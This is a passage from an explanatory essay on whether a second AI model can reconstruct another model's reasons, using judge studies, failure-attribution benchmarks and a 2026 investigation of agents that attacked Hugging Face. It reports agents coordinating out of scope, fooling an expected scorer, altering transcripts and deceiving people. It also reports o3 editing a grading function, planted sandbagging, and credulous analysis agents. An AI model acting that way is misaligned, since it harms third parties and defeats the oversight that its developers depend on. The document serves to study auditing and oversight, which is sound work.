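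Their tests of larger models without special training also show that a model may be a poor source of information about its own decisions. In one test, they added a short misleading statement to a maths problem. GPT-5.5 then gave the wrong answer in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When the researchers showed each model both versions of the problem and asked whether its answer would differ, both answered no.

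### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the different results. Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made the same comparison with an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model and found no privileged access. The difference probably comes from the tasks and the training.

On a hint question, the original model can easily work out what it would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, since the same weights will usually lead to the same answer. A second model has to estimate what the original would say. Estimating how often an answer will change over many runs is harder, because a single run doesn't contain that information. This may be why the original model's advantage was clear in the studies by Li and Guo but not in the one by Zeng.

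A model has almost no advantage over other models in describing its own behaviour in broad terms. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. A model's own answers correlated with its behaviour at 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour better, at 0.35. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The paper concludes that models have a theory of how AI systems behave rather than knowledge of themselves. A lender who asks a model "How do you usually treat postcodes?" may therefore get an answer about language models in general.

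By contrast, the question "Would you have approved this applicant with forty months in the job?" resembles the hint questions, and the first model may answer it more accurately than the second. But a lender who still has access to the first model can run the counterfactual test, which is better evidence than the model's prediction.

Differences in ability complicate the comparison. If Qwen is the better explainer, it will explain itself better than Llama does, whether or not it has privileged access. The reverse test, with Llama's behaviour as the subject, is more informative, and Zeng and colleagues found that Llama could lose it. Li and colleagues also ran tests in that direction and conclude that privileged access holds across their tasks. In one of them, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B described the 8B model's internal features less well than the 8B model did. However, the larger model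 first had to translate activations of a different size into its own. When the researchers trained that translation step in advance, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1, compared with 76.2 for the 8B model.

Training also matters. Like the untrained Qwen in the hint test, Guo and colleagues' untrained model did badly, with 14% to 18% of its explanations correct. When they trained it without the penalty on changed behaviour, its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, reversing the effect. The result depended on a training detail that a lender would never see. Commercial models may have been trained differently, and results from 8-billion-parameter models don't show whether commercial models can explain a loan refusal better than another model can.

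A closely related model may explain a decision about as well as the model that made it. In Li and colleagues' feature task, the original model scored 76.2, while two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70.3. If the first model is no longer available, another from the same family might therefore keep much of its advantage. These explainers worked from activations, though, and a related model reading a text file is less certain to do as well.

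None of the experiments by Mayne, Li, Guo and Zeng gave an outsider the first model's chain of thought, which a second model with a complete record would have. The chain of thought could make up for much of what the outsider lacks, but Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' short explanations helped predictors more than their raw chains of thought did. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, and the extra length may have made the considerations that mattered harder to find. A second model given the full reasoning would have to pick out those considerations itself.

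## Errors a second model makes when it reads a record

A second model with the first model's full reasoning has more information than the outsiders in those experiments, but it also has more text that can mislead it. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from "LLM-as-a-judge" studies, in which models grade or check other models' work. The judges usually had to give a verdict rather than explain a decision, so the studies suggest which errors a model might make with the loan file but don't measure how often it would make them.

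### Accepting the first model's account of itself

For *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers asked models to judge from transcripts whether web agents had completed their tasks. With the agents' actions and observations unchanged, altered reasoning text alone raised the judges' false positive rates by up to 90% across 800 trajectories, and warning the judges reduced the effect without removing it. (A trajectory is the transcript of one run, and a false positive here is a failed run that the judge passes as a success.)

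The judges could have checked the reasoning against the actions and screenshots, which they also had. METR's investigators noticed that the agents helping them study the Hugging Face attack were similarly credulous. A reviewing model should therefore weigh logged actions and tool results differently from the agent's reasoning. Logged actions show what the agent did and tool results come from outside it, but its reasoning consists of claims that may not agree with either. One sensible approach is to have the second model work out what happened from the actions and tool results alone, then read the reasoning and list the conflicts. If its account changes after it reads the reasoning, a person should look at the passages that changed it.

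A model's recorded actions show less about why it acted than about what it did. If an agent writes that it chose the cheapest supplier but never opened a price list, its actions are strong evidence against that reason. But actions that match a stated reason don't confirm it, and a single loan refusal gives the second model few actions to compare with the reason. A second model that sets the first model's words aside may therefore have to answer that the record doesn't show the reason.

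### Inventing details

A reconstruction can also include details that are not in the record. For example, an applicant's file might list fourteen months in the current job, and the second model might write that the applicant had recently returned to work after a period of unemployment. That detail would make the first model's refusal easier to understand, so a reader may not think to check it.

AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes, are a rough comparison because they also turn a long exchange into a short account. Ontario's Auditor General examined the procurement tests of 20 approved systems, and every one had made at least one significant error. According to Trust the Evidence's *The AI Scribe Illusion*, nine systems invented clinical details or treatment suggestions, 12 recorded incorrect information such as the wrong medication, and 17 left out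 key mental-health details in at least one test scenario.

Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that the minister responsible pointed out that these errors occurred in testing, not during real appointments. The figures also count systems that made at least one error, so they don't show how often a given note is wrong. AI scribes can also make errors in recognising speech, which a model reading text doesn't have to do.

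More of the scribes left things out than made things up. Omissions are also harder to catch in a reconstruction. If the second model invents a period of unemployment, a checker can search the file and find no mention of it, and some tools help by linking each claim to a passage. But if the model leaves out a passing remark about the neighbourhood, nothing in its explanation would prompt a checker to look for that remark.

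Some explanations that the second model invents can also pass a check against the file. Suppose it writes that the first model weighed the applicant's income against their short time in the job, fourteen months, and gave the short time more weight. A checker will find both the income and the fourteen months in the file. But the file doesn't show that the first model weighed them, which is the part of the claim that purports to explain the decision.

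### Missing the decisive step

When a run of a hundred steps fails, the reviewer first has to identify which agent and which step caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

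The Who&When benchmark consists of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. In 126 of them, software assembled the team automatically, and the run had at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system whose runs had up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total finding the decisive errors, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4o in three ways: it read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. It named the correct agent most often when it read the whole log (53.5%), and the correct step most often when it read one step at a time, though only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly 0% with all three methods.

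The two scores differ because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer can blame the right agent but the wrong step. When GPT-4o read the whole log, it chose a step within five of the correct one in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, which would tell a person roughly where to start. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A reviewer may therefore help find the weak part of a system even though its verdict on any single run is unreliable.

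Reviewers often misidentify where an error occurred because its consequences stand out more than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one Who&When log, an agent made an ordinary-looking click on the wrong thing at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps on conspicuous failed attempts to recover.

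Their method, SOAP, tries to trace such symptoms back to their source:

1. An open-weight model reads the transcript, and the software records its activations for each step.
2. The software compares these with activations from a collection of other failed runs. Most steps even in failed runs are ordinary, so a step that departs from the usual pattern gets a higher error score.
3. Attention weights inside the model indicate how much each step draws on earlier ones. The software uses them to pass part of a suspicious step's score back to the steps it drew on.
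4. The step with the highest total is the answer.

SOAP uses the activations of the model that reads the record, so it also works on transcripts from a first model whose internals only the provider can see.

Other researchers have tried more structured searches. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps, and its results suggest that a larger model alone does not reliably solve the problem. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also list the best accuracies they found in earlier publications. The table shows how often each method named the exact step.

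| Method | Automatically assembled teams | Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best GPT-4o method in 2025, without the task's correct answer | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Best prompted Qwen3.5-9B in the SOAP study | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| FALAT, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best earlier results cited by Naagarajan and Streif | 51.6% | 28% |

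The studies don't all use the same test logs, so small differences between rows mean little. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of the logs, which leaves about 29 for Magentic-One, so a single log changes the score by more than three percentage points. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out root causes from another model's activations. They report that it beat the strongest rival they tested by 5.65 points on the automatically assembled teams and 9.19 on Magentic-One.

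Reviewers have improved since 2025, when GPT-4o did worse than random choice on the shorter logs if it wasn't given the correct answer. But SOAP still names the wrong step in about two out of three Magentic-One runs. SOAP did better than the prompts that used the same Qwen model. This may be because the model's activations contain information about the error that the model doesn't give when asked. SOAP's designers also used some labelled runs to choose its settings, which may account for part of the advantage.

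### Runs with no decisive step

High scores for identifying the step where a run failed can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. On three of their sets of failed runs, always choosing the last step gave the right answer 67% to 96% of the time, without any reading of the record. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, and the researchers labeled the point where they gave up, which is usually at the end.

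They also replayed runs to look for a step after which the agent could no longer meet the customer's goal. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. In the other failures, the agent could still have succeeded at any point before it stopped.

A second model's answer may be marked wrong because nobody told the model what would count as right. When Naagarajan and Streif told a Mistral model to treat the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Anyone who asks a second model which step led to a decision should define "led to" and allow the model to answer that no single step did.

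Researchers can avoid disputes about where the error lies by planting it themselves. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, takes a correct trajectory, damages a copy in a known way and asks a judge which version is better. There are nine kinds of damage:

- a changed value in a tool call
- the wrong tool
- a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- a missing required value
- a meaningless extra value
- a missing step
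- an altered tool result
- a run that stops halfway
- repeated steps that add nothing.

The repeated steps test whether the judge prefers a transcript merely because it is longer. Each pair appears in both orders to check whether the judge favours the version that comes first.

KC reports results only for the simpler version of the test, which uses damaged text answers instead of trajectories. In English, a small Qwen model preferred the intact answer 81.5% of the time, but it gave the same verdict for only 63% of the pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. In Swahili, the figures were 66% and 48%. These are rough estimates because the test used only ten original answers per language and one judge. The inconsistency is still a good reason to ask a reviewing model the same question more than once, with the material in a different order each time.

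A lender could run a similar test on its own records by changing one tool result in a copy of a long loan investigation and checking whether the second model detects the change. This would be harder than BabelJudge because the model would not have the intact version to compare against. But planted errors tend to be cruder than natural ones, so passing the test would not show that the model can find a subtle mistake.

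### Favouring models of its own family

The second model may rate the first too highly if the same company made both. This bias is hard to measure because the high ratings may be accurate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that tried to separate favouritism from real differences in quality, for example by using tasks with answers that researchers can verify.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models answered medical questions and ranked all the answers, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Removing the scoring guidelines did not weaken the effect, and revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced it. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. But that figure includes each model's preference for its own answer, so it can't show whether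 a model also favours other models in its family.

The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026) provides better evidence on model families. It analysed 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on whether a response was acceptable. It adjusted for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses were unacceptable overall, and still found that judges were somewhat less likely to reject a response from their own family.

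The preference for related models varies between families. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave related models higher scores even after the study controlled for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that handle images as well as text, the judge favored the related model in nine of 12 pairings among models built on Qwen. These biases are often modest but can decide a close case.

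The judges in these studies scored answers, and none explained a related model's decision. A second model might more readily accept "short employment history" as a reason from a related model out of leniency, but it could also make the same mistake without being lenient. Some of the studies that *Who Judges Matters* reviews link self-preference to the high probability a judge assigns to certain text. A closely related model's rationale will often resemble what the second model would have written, and the second model may accept it for that reason alone.

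In experiments by Li and colleagues, closely related models described a model's internal features about as well as the model itself did. A lender might therefore gain accuracy by choosing a reviewer closely related to the first model, but that reviewer might also be less likely to question the first model's reasons. Adding a reviewer from another model family would guard against favouritism, though the two reviewers could still agree because they share expectations about lending.

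### Finding misconduct and finding reasons

Reviewing models do considerably better when they only have to recognise misconduct. METR (2025) built a test of this called MALT from 10,919 agent transcripts, 2,690 of which METR staff and contractors reviewed by hand. The test focuses on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the task or breaking its rules instead of doing the work, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, for instance to hide an ability.

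Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With reviewers allowed to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An auditor who depends on one reviewing model should check beforehand that it won't refuse.

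In one case that every reviewer caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the scoring function to pass every submission. It described this plan in its chain of thought.

The sandbagging cases are less natural because METR found no examples in its existing runs. It instead instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model delete references to the instruction from the reasoning. The sandbagging was often still obvious. In one transcript, the remaining reasoning includes a wish to be "a weaker model" and a plan to make some mistakes. METR warns that agents may be capable of subtler strategies, and that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that even auditors with several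 kinds of tools could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

A false positive rate of 5% also causes more trouble than it might seem to, because most records are innocent. Suppose a company has 100,000 records, 1% of them bad, and a reviewer that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad records | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
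| Innocent records | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags are correct, or about 14%. If each flag takes a person twenty minutes to check, checking them all will take more than 1,900 hours and still leave 200 bad records unnoticed. Naagarajan and Streif found the same problem with a detector that uses activations to spot failed runs. At a false positive rate of 10%, a quarter of its alerts were correct when 5% of runs had failed, but only 6% were correct when 1% had failed.

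A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the bad records. Hall and Thompson conclude that the reviewers they tested are not suitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. An auditor can make that estimate by correcting for the known error rates. In this example, the reviewer flags 5.75% of the records. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate, then dividing by 0.75, the difference between the true positive and false positive rates, gives the true figure of 1%.

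When bad records are rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5.5% of innocent records but the auditor assumed 5%, the same calculation would give about 1.7%. An auditor would need to measure the false positive rate on the company's own records, since the rate on METR's software tasks could easily differ.

A model that catches 80% of sandbagging may not be able to find the reason for 80% of decisions. Reward hacking takes place in the agent's actions, so a reviewer can recognise the edited scoring function in the transcript without knowing why o3 edited it. The loan file, however, may contain no trace of what caused the refusal.

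Even within MALT, it is harder to judge what an agent intended than what it did. METR found that access to the reasoning text helped little in catching reward hacking but was key to catching sandbagging. Deliberately bad work can look like an honest failure, so the reviewer has to rely on what the agent wrote about its aims. A reviewer of the loan refusal would have to rely on the same kind of text, which was incomplete in the planted-cue tests.

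Researchers can also score a search for misconduct more easily than a reconstruction of reasons, because the second model only has to answer yes or no, and people can settle most cases by looking at what the agent did. Failure attribution is harder to score, since the second model has to choose among all the steps, and a correct answer only locates the error. Knowing that the agent clicked on the wrong thing at step 12 doesn't show whether it misread the page or misunderstood the task. Reasons are harder still, because there is no fixed list to choose from, and people who grade the answer may only be grading how plausible it is.

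People can also correct a false accusation more easily than a false reason. Someone who follows up a mistaken flag for reward hacking will look for a rigged scoring function, find none and dismiss the flag. But checking a loan file won't reveal that "short employment history" was a false reason for a refusal, because the file will show the applicant's fourteen months of employment whatever caused the refusal.

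## The 2026 inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used reviewing models on a record far larger than a loan file, and published many of the errors they caught. The investigators could see what the first models had done and the reasons they had written down, but could not run the main model again.

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some had impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but believed an automated scorer would read their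 transcripts and fail them for it. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face and gained access to private data before the company shut them out on 13 July.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer. One covered the sequence of key actions, and a separate one covered the agents' reasoning and how it changed. METR published the answers on 26 August.

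The Indian Express reports that the three could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July, then brought them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

By the last visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. Three people who each read a novel a day would need about nine years to finish them.

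Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that OpenAI supplied for reading the records. The investigators used about $400,000 in free API credits to run it.

They set up GPT-5.6 Sol as "analysis agents", which often managed sub-agents of their own. Much of the work consisted of twelve searches through the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. A search went roughly like this:

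1. GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript in sections and listed the passages that best showed the behaviour.
2. For each passage, it wrote an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5 for how important or interesting the passage was.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text, and wrote a report with examples.
4. The investigators read the report, if they had time, and checked some of the passages themselves.

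The investigators used models to shorten a record that was too long to read, so a person usually saw a passage only if a model had picked it out first. But the analysis agents themselves wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what several searches produced.

### How complete the record was

The message board and the transcripts were separate records, so the investigators could use one to check the other. They randomly sampled 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments. For each message, an analysis agent searched the transcripts for the action that had posted it. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the author's transcript ended too early or was missing a stretch of activity. It could not find the author of the remaining message.

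METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. A sample with one failure in 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95%, so the sample alone does not quite support "well over". However, OpenAI found most of the transcripts by simply searching for any agent that had used the board, which makes a large gap unlikely.

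The same check had gone badly on the second visit, when the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The analysis agent could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face to an author, and OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and then provided the fuller set.

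A reviewing model could not have determined from the first 285 transcripts how many others were missing. It could still have written a confident account of the attack in which every quotation was accurate. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on the last day.

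Even the final set had gaps. The agents' software environments sometimes restarted, which erased recent activity from the transcript. METR estimates that this removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the message board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all those the investigators found were small tests.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. These times matter for reconstructing reasons, because a message can have influenced an agent's decision only if the agent read it beforehand. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error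 was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

Those figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so the test favours the stretches where times are easiest to estimate. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times matched to within a few minutes. The estimates are good enough to put the main events in order, but an argument that depends on the order of two messages a minute apart would need more care.

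### What the analysis agents got wrong

Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous". The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Models that judge transcripts have shown the same weakness in controlled tests.

In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the behaviour, it replied that the first analysis agent might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from "the board" and, as far as the attacker knew, might have had the owner's approval too.

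The board was the message board, so the approval came from other agents there. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. The second review seemed to be a check on the first, but it repeated the mistake and made it worse. The investigators might have done better to ask who had the authority to approve the change, since nobody on the message board did.

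METR found no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but it worries that this habit affected which accounts the investigators received. The agents may have made the attackers' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their coordination more impressive, and the investigators could not read enough of the transcripts to correct for either.

Other errors were more ordinary:

- One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
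- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified entries.
- A classifier could not reliably tell attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.

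In a post quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt described the analysis agents' outputs as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Some results depended on definitions. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents in its transcripts showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of interfering with the scorer. METR thinks the classifier behind the lower figure applied its instructions too narrowly. Neither figure is simply wrong, but they give very different impressions of what the agents were trying to do.

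The human investigators also made a mistake. The term "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages and reasoning, and the investigators thought it was a phase in one of the agents' large joint projects. On the third visit, when they had enough transcripts to trace almost any message to its author, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

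The misreading would have changed the explanation a good deal. If an agent writes that it is doing something for PHASEONE, it appears to be following a shared plan under the first reading, but carrying out another agent's request under the second. The first reading was plausible, and checking the quotations would not have revealed the mistake.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. Better prompts helped somewhat. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but messages and fragments of reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the analysis agents' reports often did not highlight the most important findings.

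Better prompts could not remove the risk that GPT-5.6 Sol would mislead the investigators on purpose. The model was one of the two involved in the attack, and its copies had cooperated with other agents in work they knew to be out of bounds. METR says it could not rule out deliberate deception and is not confident that it would have noticed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader objected that this method would fail catastrophically if the models really were scheming together.

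I think this objection is strongest against the report's general impressions and weaker against results that someone can check directly. A person can check an analysis agent's claim that a certain action posted a certain message by opening the transcript, but would have to repeat the whole search to check its finding of hardly any serious deception among 1,300 transcripts. A reviewing model from another company would have reduced the risk of collusion, but could have been just as credulous.

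### Why the agents attacked

The inquiry established the sequence of events fairly well. The investigators could follow the main steps in both the message board and the transcripts, and the date Hugging Face gives for shutting the agents out matches what the agents experienced. For some technical details of the intrusion, METR relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

The evidence on participation is also good, because the actions involved in attacking a company appear in the transcript. The figure of 700 is approximate because it comes from a classifier. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

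The transcripts also contain many stated reasons. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anyone with the transcript can confirm that the agent wrote this. Many other agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but ethical concerns rarely changed what they did.

One part of the explanation depended on the agents' reasoning text, which repeatedly shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had worked out. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected. A reviewing model that knew how the test worked but saw only the agents' actions would have had trouble explaining that effort.

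METR's conclusion about motive is less certain. It says the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Part of the evidence comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Analysis agents read these transcripts and labelled every apparent reason for joining, so one agent could have several.

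| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
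| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows overlap heavily. If 97 agents had one reason and 89 had the other, at least 86 had both, so the counts cannot show which reason led an agent to join. An analysis agent also labeled each agent's primary motive, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR considers these two motives often ambiguous and did not have time to inspect the labels in detail.

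Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and then became an important coordinator, reasoned that it might find other agents' hidden logs. It wrote that even logs of failed attempts could contain something new, that it had a large budget, and that it could "help broader ecosystem". This reasoning is hard to reduce to a single motive, and a label that does so may oversimplify it.

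Some possible causes might not appear in the agents' reasoning. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they responded to requests on the message board. An agent trained this way could join an attack because others had asked it to, but mention only the scorer in its reasoning. Investigating this was outside the agreed scope.

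For a similar reason, METR also leaves open why the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR suggests that the agents may have got the idea that scorers don't look at reasoning from training or from the paper describing the test. The transcripts show that the agents assumed this, but not why.

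The choice of transcripts also limits conclusions about causes. METR explains that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, which led some of them to the message board. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. This explanation fits what the agents wrote, and I find it convincing. But the investigators studied only agents that had used the board, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands. To measure the effect of an impossible task, they would have needed to know how often agents with solvable tasks also found the board, or to run the same model on both kinds of task.

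The absence of a reason from the transcripts is also only weak evidence that the agents did not have it. METR's searches found that agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but found only rare, weak examples of agents writing about hiding from people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression and told the investigators that their own monitoring had not found anything notable so far. METR cautions that its searches could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

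### The scope OpenAI set

METR judges that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Albergotti is more pessimistic about the same inquiry, and calls using AI to monitor other models a fallback that currently falls short. The two views are compatible. With more days, three people still could not have read everything, but they could have checked more of the analysis agents' claims, including the table of motives.

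OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from the last week. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the intrusion at OpenAI probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was.

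OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Outsiders still have to trust the investigators' reading of the paraphrased extracts, and METR marks several passages as uncertain. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, says intellectual property is no excuse for limiting access, because investigators can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

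METR took no payment for the inquiry, but it acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in the future. It says these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI told The Indian Express that the collaboration sets an important precedent.

The LessWrong reader also complained that the investigators could not use the model behind 95% of the activity and apparently could not run experiments that changed one factor at a time. Another reader replied that OpenAI had at least let them return twice when the first access proved insufficient. METR had asked for more access the day before the inquiry began, in a post on investigating such incidents. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according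 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Both kinds of access would have helped with the questions about motive that the transcripts left open.

Since then, METR has asked for more access and for better protection of the records. In a post of 6 October, "AI systems could cover up misbehavior", it argues that companies should treat the tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure. The same month, it proposed a method for assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. According to Mother Jones, METR thinks that independent experimenters should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure, including training code, about as freely as an employee who works on similar questions. Investigators would then no longer have to ask the company for each new set of data and work out what it had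 left out.

Anthropic moved towards this in October. It gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and the internal tools its own risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

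In November, OpenAI announced its own outside assessments by METR and three other organisations. According to Mother Jones, a footnote in the announcement describes the scope of METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

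## Checking a reconstruction against the record and by experiment

How thoroughly someone can check a reconstruction depends on what they can access. An employee handling a complaint may have one file, while the developer can rerun the model and compute its activations. The table orders five checks by the access they usually need.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it could add about the loan refusal |
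| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace each claim to a passage | The file | Whether the details in the explanation are in the record |
| Compare many decisions | The lender's other files | Whether applicants from this postcode do worse than similar applicants elsewhere |
| Rerun the model with one change | The first model and the exact input | Whether the decision depends on the postcode or on the time in the job |
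| Resample from inside the reasoning | The raw chain of thought and a way to continue it | Which written considerations moved the model towards refusal |
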